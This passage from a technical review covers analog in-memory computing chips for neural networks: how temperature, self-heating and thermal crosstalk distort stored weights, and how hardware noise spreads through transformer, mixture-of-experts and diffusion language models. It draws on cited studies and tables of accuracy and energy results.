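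Higher leakage matters in designs that hold a signal as charge on a capacitor. A leakage current of 1 picoampere lowers the voltage on a 1 fF capacitor by 0.1 mV in 100 nanoseconds. If the leakage is 50 times larger, the voltage drops by 5 mV, more than twice the thermal noise on a capacitor of that size.

### Correcting the weights through the read voltage

Rizzo, Strangio and colleagues (2024) built a chip that runs below threshold and tested how well it could correct for its own temperature (*Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology*). The chip stores weights in two 16 × 16 arrays of floating-gate cells, which work like flash memory. After writing the weights at 30 °C, they ran a 192-weight network on the chip to recognize handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in 4 × 4 pixel images.

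When the chip warmed by 30 degrees, some weights were wrong by more than 75%. All the weights grew, but the small ones grew by a larger factor, roughly according to

w(T) ∝ w(T0)^(T0/T)

where T0 is the absolute temperature at writing and T is the temperature now. Two weights that differ by a factor of 10 at 30 °C differ by a factor of only about 8 at 60 °C. Cells with the same weight also responded differently from one another.

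Scaling all the weights by the same factor would not, in principle, change which digits this network picks. But on the chip, the larger currents at 60 °C pushed the amplifiers toward their voltage limit, which distorted the largest outputs. At 10 °C, the signals were small, so the noise was larger relative to them.

Rizzo and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the read voltage by 3 mV for each degree of warming, from 1.15 V at 30 °C to 1.06 V at 60 °C. A lower read voltage shrinks the weights and shifts their ratios in the opposite direction to heat, so it corrects much of the growth the weights share and part of the distortion in their ratios. It can't correct the random differences between cells. The same network in software scored 85%.

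| Temperature | Accuracy with a fixed read voltage | Accuracy with the corrected voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| 30 °C | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 60 °C | 70.9% | 83.0% |

The tiny network limits how far these results carry over, but few chips have had their accuracy measured across temperatures at all.

*Temperature-Insensitive Analog Vector-by-Matrix Multiplier Based on 55 nm NOR Flash Memory Cells* (2016) describes a flash design that corrects part of the shift automatically. Each input passes through a flash cell at the edge of the array, and this cell shares its gate voltage with the cells that store the weights. Heat affects both the edge cell and the weight cell, so the ratio of their currents, which represents the weight, changes less than either current does. With ideal cells, warming from 25 to 85 °C would leave a weight of 1 unchanged but raise a weight of 0.5 to 0.56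 and a weight of 0.1 to 0.15. The design reduces the remaining shift by subtracting the currents of paired cells.

### Amplifiers and converters

Amplifiers depend on transconductance, which is how much a transistor's current changes per unit change in gate voltage. Below threshold, transconductance is proportional to the current divided by the absolute temperature, so at constant current it falls by 20% between 25 and 100 °C. Designers often raise the current as the chip warms to compensate, but the correction is never perfect and may differ between columns.

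An ADC measures the signal against a reference voltage or current. If the reference falls by 2%, every output reads about 2% too high. A good reference might drift by 50 parts per million per degree, or about 0.4% over 75 degrees. At full scale, that is an error of about one step of an 8-bit ADC.

*Approximate ADCs for In-Memory Computing* (2024) describes a converter without fixed voltage steps, in which the column current sets the speed of an oscillator and a counter turns that speed into a number. Changes in temperature affect all such converters on a chip in a similar way, so one correction to the digital outputs can remove most of the resulting error. Random differences between the converters need a separate correction for each one.

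Designs that add charge on capacitors should be less sensitive to heat, because their result depends mainly on the ratio between capacitors, which hardly changes with temperature. *PICO-RAM* (2024) reports measurements from −40 to 105 °C on such a chip, which stores its weights in SRAM. Under normal conditions, an image classifier running on the chip scored 90.7% on a ten-category test and 66.2% on a hundred-category test. Its score fell by 1.0 percentage point on the ten-category test at −40 °C and by 0.7 points on the hundred-category test at 105 °C.

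The random noise in this chip averaged 0.4 of an ADC step. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues described earlier, that much noise left a language model little better than guessing. Their arrays and converters differed, but the comparison suggests that a chip can tolerate heat well and still be too noisy for a language model.

### The BrainScaleS-2 experiment

Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, measured how heat changes the arithmetic of a whole analog chip, BrainScaleS-2. The chip is designed to imitate biological neurons but can also multiply matrices. It stores each weight as a 6-bit digital number with a sign, so all the error comes from the circuits.

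In each BrainScaleS-2 cell, the weight sets the size of a current and the input sets how long it flows. The charge from a column of cells collects at a circuit called a neuron, where an amplifier passes it to a capacitor and an 8-bit ADC reads the result. Calibration adjusts settings on the chip to make the neurons and cells respond more alike. For example, it reduces the variation in pulse length to 0.3 nanoseconds, according to *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020).

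Summ and colleagues heated the chip with a heat gun from its normal 40 °C to about 90 °C in six minutes and let it cool for ten, measuring every 10 seconds. Each measurement consisted of 100 multiplications of a random 128 × 256 matrix by a random input vector. They compared the outputs with exact results and calculated the chip's gain:

G = median of (chip output / exact output)

The error of each output is then

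error = chip output − G × exact output

For each neuron, they treated the average error over the 100 multiplications as systematic error and the standard deviation as noise. The matrices and inputs changed with each multiplication, so the standard deviation also includes systematic errors that depend on the input, such as a wrong gain in one neuron. The method therefore probably overstates noise and understates systematic error.

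At 40 °C, most neurons had an average error near zero, and noise was the larger problem in many of them. As the chip warmed, the average errors moved away from zero by different amounts and in different directions, though one neuron that started with a large error improved.

The measured noise fell as the chip warmed, although the square-root law would have raised thermal noise by about 8%. The amplifier's gain also fell, which reduced the noise that entered before the amplifier. The signal shrank slightly more than the noise, so the ratio of noise to signal rose a little. For example, if the signal falls from 100 to 80 and the noise from 2 to 1.7, the ratio rises from 2% to about 2.1%. The ratio of total error to signal rose much more, and Summ and colleagues concluded that systematic errors caused most of the damage.

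One factor for the whole chip could correct the falling gain, but not the separate errors of the neurons.

### Accuracy on spoken words

Summ and colleagues also used the chip to run a small three-layer network that sorts recordings of spoken words into ten categories. The first layer has 2,560 inputs, so the chip had to process it in several passes, and the noise from each pass added up. They estimated a noise level of 5.4 in this layer, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the other two.

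Researchers calibrated the chip at 40, 60 and 80 °C, and tested each calibration at operating temperatures from 40 to 90 °C with networks trained in four ways.

| Training method | What the network met in training | Accuracy when the temperature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | Rounding and the chip's gain | Least robust |
| Standard noisy training | The same, plus noise of a fixed size | Much more robust |
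| Variance-aware noisy training | The same, with noise whose size varied between examples | Slightly better again, mainly away from the calibration temperature |
| Hardware in the loop | The real chip's outputs, after noisy training in software | Generally the best, but dependent on the calibration |

Networks trained in software were most accurate near the calibration temperature. Calibrating at 60 °C instead of 40 °C moved the accuracy peak to about 60 °C.

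Networks trained on the real chip behaved differently. Summ and colleagues always ran the chip at 40 °C during this training, even with the settings from the 60 or 80 °C calibration, because training at high temperatures would have taken too long. These networks learned to work with a chip cooler than its calibration temperature, so they did well below that temperature and lost accuracy quickly above it. A high calibration temperature therefore worked best, since it was above most operating temperatures. A network trained with the 60 °C settings stayed accurate over nearly the whole range when the chip used the 80 °C calibration.

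Variance-aware training helped only a little more than ordinary noisy training because it varies the size of random noise, while the main errors on this chip were fixed offsets that differed between neurons. These offsets changed predictably with temperature, so Summ and colleagues suggest including them in training, which would require measuring each chip separately. All their results come from one chip and a small network.

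A heat gun warms the chip from outside. In normal use, a chip also heats itself, and some parts get much hotter than others.

### Heat from the cells

A cell warms when current passes through it. The power is the square of the voltage times the conductance, and the temperature rise is

ΔT = P × R_th

where P is the power and R_th is the thermal resistance, which describes how hard it is for heat to escape. Cells with large weights and strong inputs heat up most. A cell's temperature can therefore depend on the data as well as on the weather in the room.

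Pande, Chakrabarti and Chakravorty (2023), in *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays*, simulated a 3 × 3 array of resistive cells with 80-nanometer gaps between them. When only the center cell conducted, at 2.45 microwatts (µW), it warmed by 18 K. When all nine cells conducted, it warmed by about 100 K because its neighbors also heated it. Heat traveled most easily along the metal lines that the cells share. Neighboring cells less than 160 nanometers apart could be so closely linked that one warmed by more than half as much as the other.

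These are worst-case figures. The 25 µS cell in the earlier examples, read at 0.1 V, uses only 0.25 µW, which would warm it by about 1.8 K on its own and by about 10 K if all nine cells conducted equally. A 5 µS cell would warm by less than 0.5 K on its own.

Thermal resistance also depends heavily on the cell. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) simulates a molecular memory cell that warms by only 0.00238 K at 45.6 µW. Its thermal resistance is therefore 52 K per watt, less than 1/100,000 of the filament cell's. The cell loses about 63% of the extra heat within 128 nanoseconds after the read voltage switches off.

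Repeated reading can turn a temporary rise in temperature into a lasting error. Pande and colleagues simulated repeated read pulses of 0.3 V and 100 microseconds. Heat helped the voltage change the cells' conductance, and the higher conductance produced more heat. The effect was negligible for the first 10,000 reads. After 200,000 reads, heat from neighboring cells had reduced the accuracy of the multiplication by an additional 8% to 23%, depending on how many cells were in the high-conductance state. Chips typically use much shorter pulses. If the effect depends only on the total time under voltage, 10,000 of the simulated reads equal about 8 million pulses of 127 nanoseconds.

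Writing heats cells more than reading does. Smagulova and colleagues cite an experiment on copper and tantalum-oxide cells in which repeatedly switching one cell reduced the performance of its nearest neighbors. The degradation reached 80% for neighbors on the same copper line and 67% for those on the same platinum line, but only 19% for a diagonal neighbor that shared neither.

### Hot spots

The model in *Thermal-Aware Compilation of Spiking Neural Networks to Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) calculates a phase-change cell's temperature by adding the heat from the cell's own current to the heat from its neighbors and surroundings. On a large chip, the surroundings often matter most, because converters and digital circuits use much of the power. In one design that Smagulova and colleagues describe, the hottest parts of each row were next to the ADC and the memory, so the designers put temperature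 sensors there.

Smagulova and colleagues also compare power density, the power used per unit of chip area. The commercial AI processors they list use less than 0.5 watts per square millimeter, while most of the resistive-memory designs use more, and one reaches 2. A chip's temperature also depends on its workload. In one study they cite, the same chip's temperature varied by up to 17 K depending on which of three image classifiers it ran. A calibration made with one network may therefore be wrong for another, even if the room temperature stays the same.

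### Memory stacked on logic

Stacking chips shortens the distance data travels, but heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones to reach the heat sink. Suppose a stack has three processor layers using 20 watts each and one memory layer using 5 watts, and each layer adds 0.2 K per watt of thermal resistance. If the memory is next to the heat sink, all 65 watts pass through its resistance, and it warms by 65 × 0.2 = 13 K. If it is farthest away, the temperature rises across all four layers add up, and it warms by (65 + 45 + 25 + 5) × 0.2 = 28 K.

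Dhingra and colleagues simulated a stacked chip with one layer of resistive memory for the feed-forward matrices and three layers of GPU-type processors for attention. Placing the memory farthest from the heat sink gave the lowest peak temperature, 78 °C, but the memory itself reached that peak. Placing it next to the heat sink cooled the memory to 57 °C but raised the peak, now in the processors, to 81 °C. The cooler position would also reduce the conductance shifts that their noise formula leaves out.

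*Tasa* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a digital accelerator running a language model with 66 billion weights. Four layers of ordinary memory sat on top of a logic chip with 48 cores. The logic chip reached about 89 °C and the memory 83 to 86 °C (the paper prints 362 °C and 356 to 359 °C, but these figures are evidently in kelvin). Hot spots differed in temperature by up to 11.1 °C in the stack, against 2.5 °C in a flat design with the same power. Increasing the number of cores from 24 to 72 raised the peak temperature by 23.3 °C in the stack and 15.3 °C in the flat design. Spreading the cores out lowered the peak by about 10 °C but made the chip 2.25 times larger.

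Other studies give very different temperatures, largely because they assume different power levels. *H3DFact* (2024) simulates a small three-layer chip with resistive memory at 46.8 to 47.8 °C, compared with 44 °C for a flat version. *HPIM* (2025) estimates that the memory stack in its language-model accelerator stays below 44 °C. Dhingra and colleagues calculated 120 to 142 °C for two earlier transformer accelerators that compute inside stacked memory. Ordinary memory starts to lose data above 95 °C. For one of the two accelerators, they assumed that every computing unit runs at once, which gives about 8 watts per square millimeter, 16 times the power density of a modern GPU.

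Long periods at high temperature also shorten the life of resistive memory. Smagulova and colleagues cite a simulated 3D stack in which the memory reached 380 K (107 °C) and lasted less than 2.6 years, compared with an expected minimum of about 8 years.

Uneven temperatures are a particular problem when one weight matrix covers many arrays. Suppose amorphous phase-change cells with an activation energy of 0.20 eV sit in two arrays, one at 80 °C and the other 11.1 °C hotter, the gap that He and colleagues found between hot spots. The hotter cells conduct about 22% more. If the partial sums should be 5 in the hot array and −4 in the cool one, the total should be 1, but the chip adds 6.1 and −4 and gets 2.1. Scaling the total by one chip-wide factor cannot fix this, because the error depends on how the sum divides between the arrays. Each array needs a correction based on its own temperature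 before the digital logic adds the results.

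## How hardware errors spread through a language model

A language model passes each token through dozens of blocks and then uses every token it writes as input for the next token. An error in one weight can therefore fade, combine with other errors, or change a word that the rest of the answer depends on. Most researchers study this by adding random errors to a trained model's weights in software and measuring how much worse the model gets. They use different scales for these errors, so a noise level of 0.02 in one paper can do as much harm as 0.1 in another.

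### Two scales for noise

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, simulated small language models on resistive memory. They divided each matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 weights and scaled the noise to the largest weight in each block:

error = σ × (largest weight in the block) × r

Here σ is the noise level and r is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, scaled the noise to each weight instead:

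error = σ × (the weight itself) × r

If the largest weight in a block is 0.5, block-scaled noise of 0.02 gives every weight in the block a typical error of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. That error is 2% of the largest weight but 50% of a weight of 0.02. Weight-scaled noise of 0.1 gives each weight a typical error of 10% of its own value, which is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for the smaller weight.

An array's output depends on all the weights in a column, so the average error per weight is a useful comparison. If the typical weight in this block is 0.1, both kinds of noise give an average error of about 0.01 per weight, and the output errors are about the same size. A block-scaled noise level can be converted to a weight-scaled one by multiplying it by the largest weight and dividing by the typical weight. That factor is 5 in this example and about 3.7 for a 64 × 64 block of weights that follow a bell curve.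 One unusually large weight raises the factor because it increases the noise on the other 4,095 weights in its block.

The error in real cells fits neither scale exactly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a formula fitted to measurements of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. In this formula, one part of the error is a fixed share of the largest weight in the column, and the rest changes with the weight itself.

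| Weight, relative to the largest in the column | Typical error, relative to the largest weight | Typical error, relative to the weight itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | – |
| 0.04 | 2.2% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |

Weight-scaled noise leaves weights near zero almost exact, so it understates the errors in this type of memory. Block-scaled noise doesn't depend on the size of each individual weight, so it understates the errors of the largest ones.

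### From the projections to the attention weights

Each block first projects each token into a query, a key and a value. An error in a value enters the attention output in proportion to that value's attention weight. Errors in queries and keys change the attention scores, and therefore the weights that softmax computes from them.

If noise shifts the earlier example's scores from 2 and 1 to 1.7 and 1.2, the shares change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38. An error that adds the same amount to both scores does not change the shares, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. A loss of gain reduces that difference, so if both scores shrink by 20%, to 1.6 and 0.8, the shares become 0.69 and 0.31.

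Random errors also tend to spread attention over irrelevant tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and 300 irrelevant tokens score 0. The relevant token gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 300) = 91% of the attention. If noise raises half of the 300 scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, each raised score counts as 2.72 and each lowered score as 0.37. The average is 1.54 instead of 1, and the relevant token's share falls to 87%. With 3,000 irrelevant tokens, the same noise lowers its share from 50% to 39%, so noise should affect long texts more.

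Rahman and Qian found both effects in simulation. They used IBM's AIHWKIT software to model phase-change arrays with read noise, output noise, drift, and weight noise of 0.05 relative to the maximum conductance. In RoBERTa, a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage, they compared the attention shares with and without noise using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The divergence increased with depth and peaked in the last layers. A small group of attention heads (calculations that run side by side in a block) changed much more than the rest. Noise spread attention more widely in some heads and focused it in others, but spreading was more common.

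RoBERTa and BERT, a similar model, lost little accuracy on inputs of up to 64 tokens but lost more than five points of F1 on inputs of 257 to 320 tokens. F1 measures how well a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

Rahman and Qian tested older models that read text but do not write it. Noise lowered these models' scores by one to three points on sentence classification and by up to six on question answering. Rahman and Qian also tested two models that generate text, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

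| Weight noise, relative to maximum conductance | Output noise | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.02 | −1.3 points | −1.4 points |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −7.1 points | −6.4 points |

These losses are modest, but a multiple-choice question requires a single decision, so the test does not show what happens when the model has to write hundreds of tokens.

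### Which matrices are most sensitive

To find the weakest matrices, Rahman and Qian left noise in only one kind of matrix at a time. Noise did the most damage in the query, key and value projections and less in the attention output projection. The feed-forward matrices were the most robust, at least in sentence classification. They concluded that noise disrupts where the model attends more than what it does with the information. They ran this test only on the models that do not generate text.

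Lammie (2026), in *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, ran a similar test on GPT-2-small, an older language model with 12 blocks and 124 million weights. Lammie added noise to one matrix at a time, at 0.023 of the weight range, and measured how much perplexity rose. The table gives averages over ten random draws of the noise.

| Matrix with noise | Rise in perplexity |
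|---|---|
| Attention output, 1st block | 33.1 |
| First feed-forward matrix, 2nd block | 14.0 |
| Second feed-forward matrix, 1st block | 12.8 |
| First feed-forward matrix, 3rd block | 11.8 |
| Attention output, 12th block | 7.3 |
| Output layer, which scores the possible next tokens | 6.4 |
| Query, key and value (one combined matrix), any block | About 1 to 3 |
| Attention output, 3rd to 11th blocks | Less than 0.22 |

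The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Rahman and Qian put noise into the query, key and value projections of every block at once. If Lammie's effects added up, twelve matrices at 1 to 3 points each would raise perplexity by 12 to 36 points, about as much as noise in the single worst matrix. Lammie warns that noise in several layers may do more harm than the sum. The attention output projection still looks more fragile in GPT-2 than in models that don't generate text, so a ranking from one type of model may not hold for another.

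The ranking also depends on the kind of error. For rounding errors in the ADCs, Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each output of LLaMA-2-7B affects its predictions. When only 20% of the computation could use high-resolution ADCs, their method assigned most of them to the value projection, the attention output projection and the second feed-forward matrix. The outputs of the last two are added directly to the vector that all later blocks take as input.

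Digital chips show a similar pattern when a fault corrupts a number. *ReaLM* (2025) and *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) both found that the attention output and second feed-forward matrices are sensitive to these faults, while the query and key projections tolerate them much better. *ReaLM* traces this to the normalization that follows the sensitive matrices. Normalization divides a token's vector by its overall size, so one huge error shrinks all the other numbers. If a vector has 4,096 numbers of size 1 and a fault adds 640 to one of them, normalization makes the others about ten times too small. Analog noise spreads small errors over all the numbers, so this explanation only partly applies to analog chips.

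The output layer is another weak point, and was the most vulnerable part of the small model Qwen3-0.6B in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026). Designs that compute the first and last layers digitally, such as the one Karfakis and Gupta simulated, avoid analog errors in those layers.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Each block adds its result to the token's vector without replacing what is already there, so an error from an early block stays in the vector and every later block reads it.

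Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027), in *ABNAT*, measured how noise changes attention in ViT-Tiny, a 12-block transformer that classifies images. They represented each 8-bit weight with one cell per bit and scaled the noise to the value in each cell. The KL divergence between the attention shares with and without noise stayed low and nearly level through the first eight blocks, then rose steeply in the last four. Across noise levels and random draws, the average divergence had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy. Stronger noise increases both, so the correlation alone does not show that distorted attention causes the loss.

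A training experiment by Yao and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a noisy copy of the model to reproduce a noise-free copy's attention shares and final predictions, as well as the correct labels. The table shows the results for ViT-Tiny at a noise level of 0.20 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training with noise | 2.1% |
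| Ordinary training with noise | 58.9% |
| The same, also matching the noise-free copy's predictions | 62.5% |
| The same, also matching its attention shares | 70.1% |

Attention matching reduced the average divergence to 0.18, compared with 1.27 for ordinary noise training. Matching attention in only the last four blocks gave an average accuracy of 79.7% over four noise levels, compared with 80.1% for matching all twelve. Matching the last four also worked better than matching the first four or the middle four.

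All of these results are for a vision model. Yao and colleagues tested two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, at the same noise level. Attention matching lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 7,682 to 1,813 and the larger one's from 2,330 to 941. A perplexity of 941 is equivalent to choosing among 941 equally likely tokens, so neither model was usable.

Tests that change the hardware suggest that designers should not protect the last blocks first, despite the steep rise there. Wu and colleagues simulated Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, with block-scaled noise of 0.02. They stored one group of seven layers twice and averaged the two copies, which reduces independent noise. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, with the standard deviation over five runs.

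| Layers stored twice | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% ± 2.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 17.7% ± 0.9 |
| 8 to 14 | 13.1% ± 4.1 |
| 15 to 21 | 15.2% ± 1.3 |
| 22 to 28 | 10.9% ± 2.7 |

Protecting the first seven layers helped most, and protecting the last seven did not help at all. However, protecting the first seven was only slightly better than protecting the middle layers, and on a science test protecting the middle groups worked slightly better, with large differences between runs. Lammie's results are clearer evidence for protecting early layers, since the four most sensitive matrices in GPT-2 were all in the first three blocks.

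Late blocks can show the most distortion even if early blocks cause most of it. Suppose each of 28 blocks adds an independent error of the same size and also enlarges the error it receives by 10%. The error after the last block is then about 31 times as large as after the first. The first seven blocks account for about 74% of the variance of the final error, and the last seven for about 1%. Yao and colleagues measured where the distortion appears, while Wu and colleagues changed where the noise enters. Training the late blocks probably works because it adjusts them to the errors they receive.

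### Errors that change the route

Some models replace the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a small matrix called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. These mixture-of-experts models suit analog arrays because the weights of idle experts can stay in place without using energy. But the router can turn a small error into a large one. If the last two candidates for selection score 2.1 and 2.0, and only one can be chosen, a shift of just over 0.1 can send the token through a different expert with different weights.

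*ROMER* tested four such models in simulation with weight-scaled noise, ADC rounding and settings calibrated on a real chip. Without noise, the 7-billion-weight model OLMoE spread its tokens fairly evenly over its experts. With noise, a few experts processed a large share of the tokens and many processed very few. The variance of the router's scores nearly doubled on average and tripled in some early layers.

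Noise therefore seems to concentrate tokens on a few experts during routing but to scatter attention. This is probably because the scores start out differently. When they are nearly equal, random errors push a few ahead of the rest, but when one score is already far ahead, the errors mostly raise the combined weight of the others.

The ROMER method makes two changes without retraining. It overwrites the least-used experts with copies of the most-used ones, so that two noisy results can be averaged, which halves the variance of their error. It also pulls the router's scores toward the middle, so that experts that noise has wrongly scored high stand out less. At room temperature, noise raised OLMoE's perplexity from 10.48 to 11.45, and the two changes together lowered it to 10.82.

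Replacing too many experts makes the model worse. In Qwen3-30B at room temperature, replacing six experts lowered perplexity from 11.61 to 10.98, but replacing 16 raised it to 25.44. The harm from noise also varies widely within the paper. In another test, noise raised OLMoE's perplexity from 12 to 58. The method's benefit is therefore hard to state as a single number.

Although routing can fail, the experts themselves are fairly robust. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* reports that putting only OLMoE's attention matrices, which hold 3.88% of its weights, on analog hardware reduced accuracy more than putting experts that hold 81.5% of the weights there. Every token passes through the attention matrices, while each expert processes only some of the tokens. These tests added noise to the experts' matrices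 and not to the router, so they don't contradict the ROMER results.

### From one token to the next

After the last block, the model scores every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. Noise matters most when the top scores are close. A shift of 0.2 can change the choice if the best two tokens score 5.0 and 4.9, but it hardly matters if they score 5.0 and 3.0.

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write from left to right and cannot go back. Once such a model picks a token, it is committed to it, and every later token depends on it. Writing "big" instead of "large" does no harm, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. If each token has a probability p of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens survives is

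(1 − p)ⁿ

| Length of answer | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 98% | 82% |
| 300 tokens | 74% | 5% |
| 2,000 tokens | 14% | Almost 0% |

Noise that barely affects a one-line answer can thus ruin a long solution. The formula is only a rough guide, because models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, and errors on a real chip are not independent. A badly written cell gives the same wrong weight for every token, so the chip may fail repeatedly on one kind of problem and handle others well. Persistence also matters in digital hardware, where *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that faults in the stored weights disturbed the whole answer and caused a lasting loss of accuracy. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that an analog KV cache would add its own errors, mostly through the first and most recent tokens.

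### A small model solving math problems

Wu and colleagues tested how noise affects longer answers. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, at four levels of block-scaled noise. The model answered every question eight times, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and they repeated each test with five random sets of errors. Besides MATH-500, they used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy and estimated energy use on MATH-500.

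| Noise level | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | Energy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, on a GPU | 57.1% | 27.0% | 51.5% | 1.43 J |
| 0.005 | 56.8% | 24.3% | 49.6% | 0.04 J |
| 0.01 | 53.6% | 23.7% | 40.5% | 0.06 J |
| 0.015 | 49.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 0.33 J |
| 0.02 | 39.8% | 14.7% | 11.4% | 2.63 J |

Math scores fell the most, as the formula for long answers would suggest. The chance that at least one of eight answers was right also fell, from 78.0% to 30.9%. The science scores are less informative, because the questions have four choices and the noise-free model did little better than guessing. A score of 14.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

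The simulated analog chip used far less energy than the GPU at low noise, but almost twice as much as the GPU at the highest noise level. The noisy model wrote much longer responses. On MATH-500, about 5% of its wrong responses had no final answer at the lowest noise level, compared with 52% at the highest. Energy per operation therefore does not show how much energy the chip needs to produce a correct answer.

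Wu and colleagues also simulated stuck cells by flipping each of the seven bits that set a weight's fine value with a probability of 1%. With no other noise, this lowered the MATH-500 score only from 51.5% to 47.5%. The test probably understates the harm from stuck cells, because such a flip can change a weight by at most a factor of about two, and a cell stuck at high conductance can change it far more.

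They then tried three remedies that need no retraining:

- **Thinking mode**, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, improved accuracy at noise levels up to 0.01 but took 5 to 18 times as many tokens. At 0.02, the model stopped reasoning and repeated phrases such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
- **Worked examples** in the prompt kept the answers shorter and cut the energy use at the highest noise level from 2.63 J to 0.60 J, but accuracy was lower at every level.
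- **Extra copies** of matrices, with averaged outputs, worked best. At a noise level of 0.02, four copies of each feed-forward network raised the MATH-500 score from 11.4% to 30.1% and cut the energy use to 0.22 J. Four copies of each attention module raised it to 25.1%, with an energy use of 0.45 J.

Copying the feed-forward networks improved accuracy more than copying the attention modules, but the feed-forward networks also take up more of the chip. Four copies of the feed-forward networks added 118 square millimeters and 18.7 points of accuracy, while four copies of the attention modules added 85 square millimeters and 13.7 points. Both gained about 0.16 points per square millimeter, so this test does not favor either, and it does not contradict the finding that the attention projections are more fragile.

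Finally, Wu and colleagues made four copies of only the first quarter of the layers in two larger models. With noise of 0.02, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 74.0% to 19.0% on MATH-500, and the copies raised its score to 53.8%. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 15.8% to 7.6%, and the copies raised its score only to 8.5%. The noisy Qwen model again used more energy than the GPU, but the noisy Llama model used only about an eighth as much, so noise does not always cause runaway answers.

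### Models that can delay a decision

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many rounds, usually beginning with the tokens predicted with the highest confidence. A position whose token is uncertain can stay blank until its neighbors are filled. Feng and colleagues asked whether this order makes the models more tolerant of analog errors.

One study compared Llama-3 8B, an autoregressive model, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of the same depth and width, mainly on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. The simulations kept the same weight errors throughout each test, as a real chip would. The study also compared two models of each type on eight benchmarks. Without noise, the autoregressive models were more accurate. At a weight-scaled noise level of 0.1, that lead had disappeared, and at 0.3 the diffusion models were ahead on every benchmark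 by 20 to 45 points.

Feng and colleagues found no consistent advantage from drawing new errors for every round, which is evidence against the explanation that the many rounds average out the noise. They then forced small diffusion models to settle a token at a chosen round. Delaying the decision from the first round to round 8 reduced the rate of mismatches afterward from 83.5% to 26.5% in a model with 45 million weights, and from 85% to 30% in one with 125 million. This supports the idea that committing to a token early spreads errors.

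Commitment probably doesn't explain all of the diffusion model's advantage. Feng and colleagues also trained small models of both types under matching conditions and measured their loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts a given text. In a standard loss test, the model never builds on its own mistakes, yet on analog hardware the loss rose by 0.75% in the autoregressive model with 125 million weights and by only 0.19% in the matching diffusion model. The diffusion model's loss was still slightly higher, at 3.242 against 3.207.

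These measurements were made on a cluster of 16 flash chips with 28-nanometer memory. The chips performed the matrix multiplications of the attention projections and feed-forward networks, and digital hardware did the rest. Feng and colleagues give the system's effective weight-scaled noise level as 0.15.

| Model | GSM8K, digital | GSM8K, with flash chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | −23.6 points |
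| LLaDA-8B, 256 rounds | 70.2% | 62.8% | −7.4 points |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to running a large language model on analog hardware, but it does not demonstrate a complete model on a chip. Feng and colleagues warn that their deployment diagram is not evidence that the whole model runs on the dies. To hold all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight model at once, each of the 16 chips would have to store more than 400 million weights, about 18 times as many as the IBM and Micron device holds. The comparison is also uneven, because the two models were trained on different data and given different numbers of worked examples in their prompts.

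More rounds make the diffusion model more accurate and more tolerant of noise, but the cost rises almost in proportion.

| Rounds | GSM8K, digital | GSM8K, with flash chips | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 s | 410 mJ |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.42 s | 801 mJ |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 s | 1,590 mJ |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 s | 3,150 mJ |

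With 128 rounds, LLaDA was slightly less accurate on the flash chips than Llama-3. It needed 512 rounds to come within three points of its digital score, which took almost four times as much energy as 128 rounds. Feng and colleagues report energy use only for diffusion models, so their measurements don't show which type of model uses less energy per correct answer.

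## Language model accuracy as the chip gets hotter

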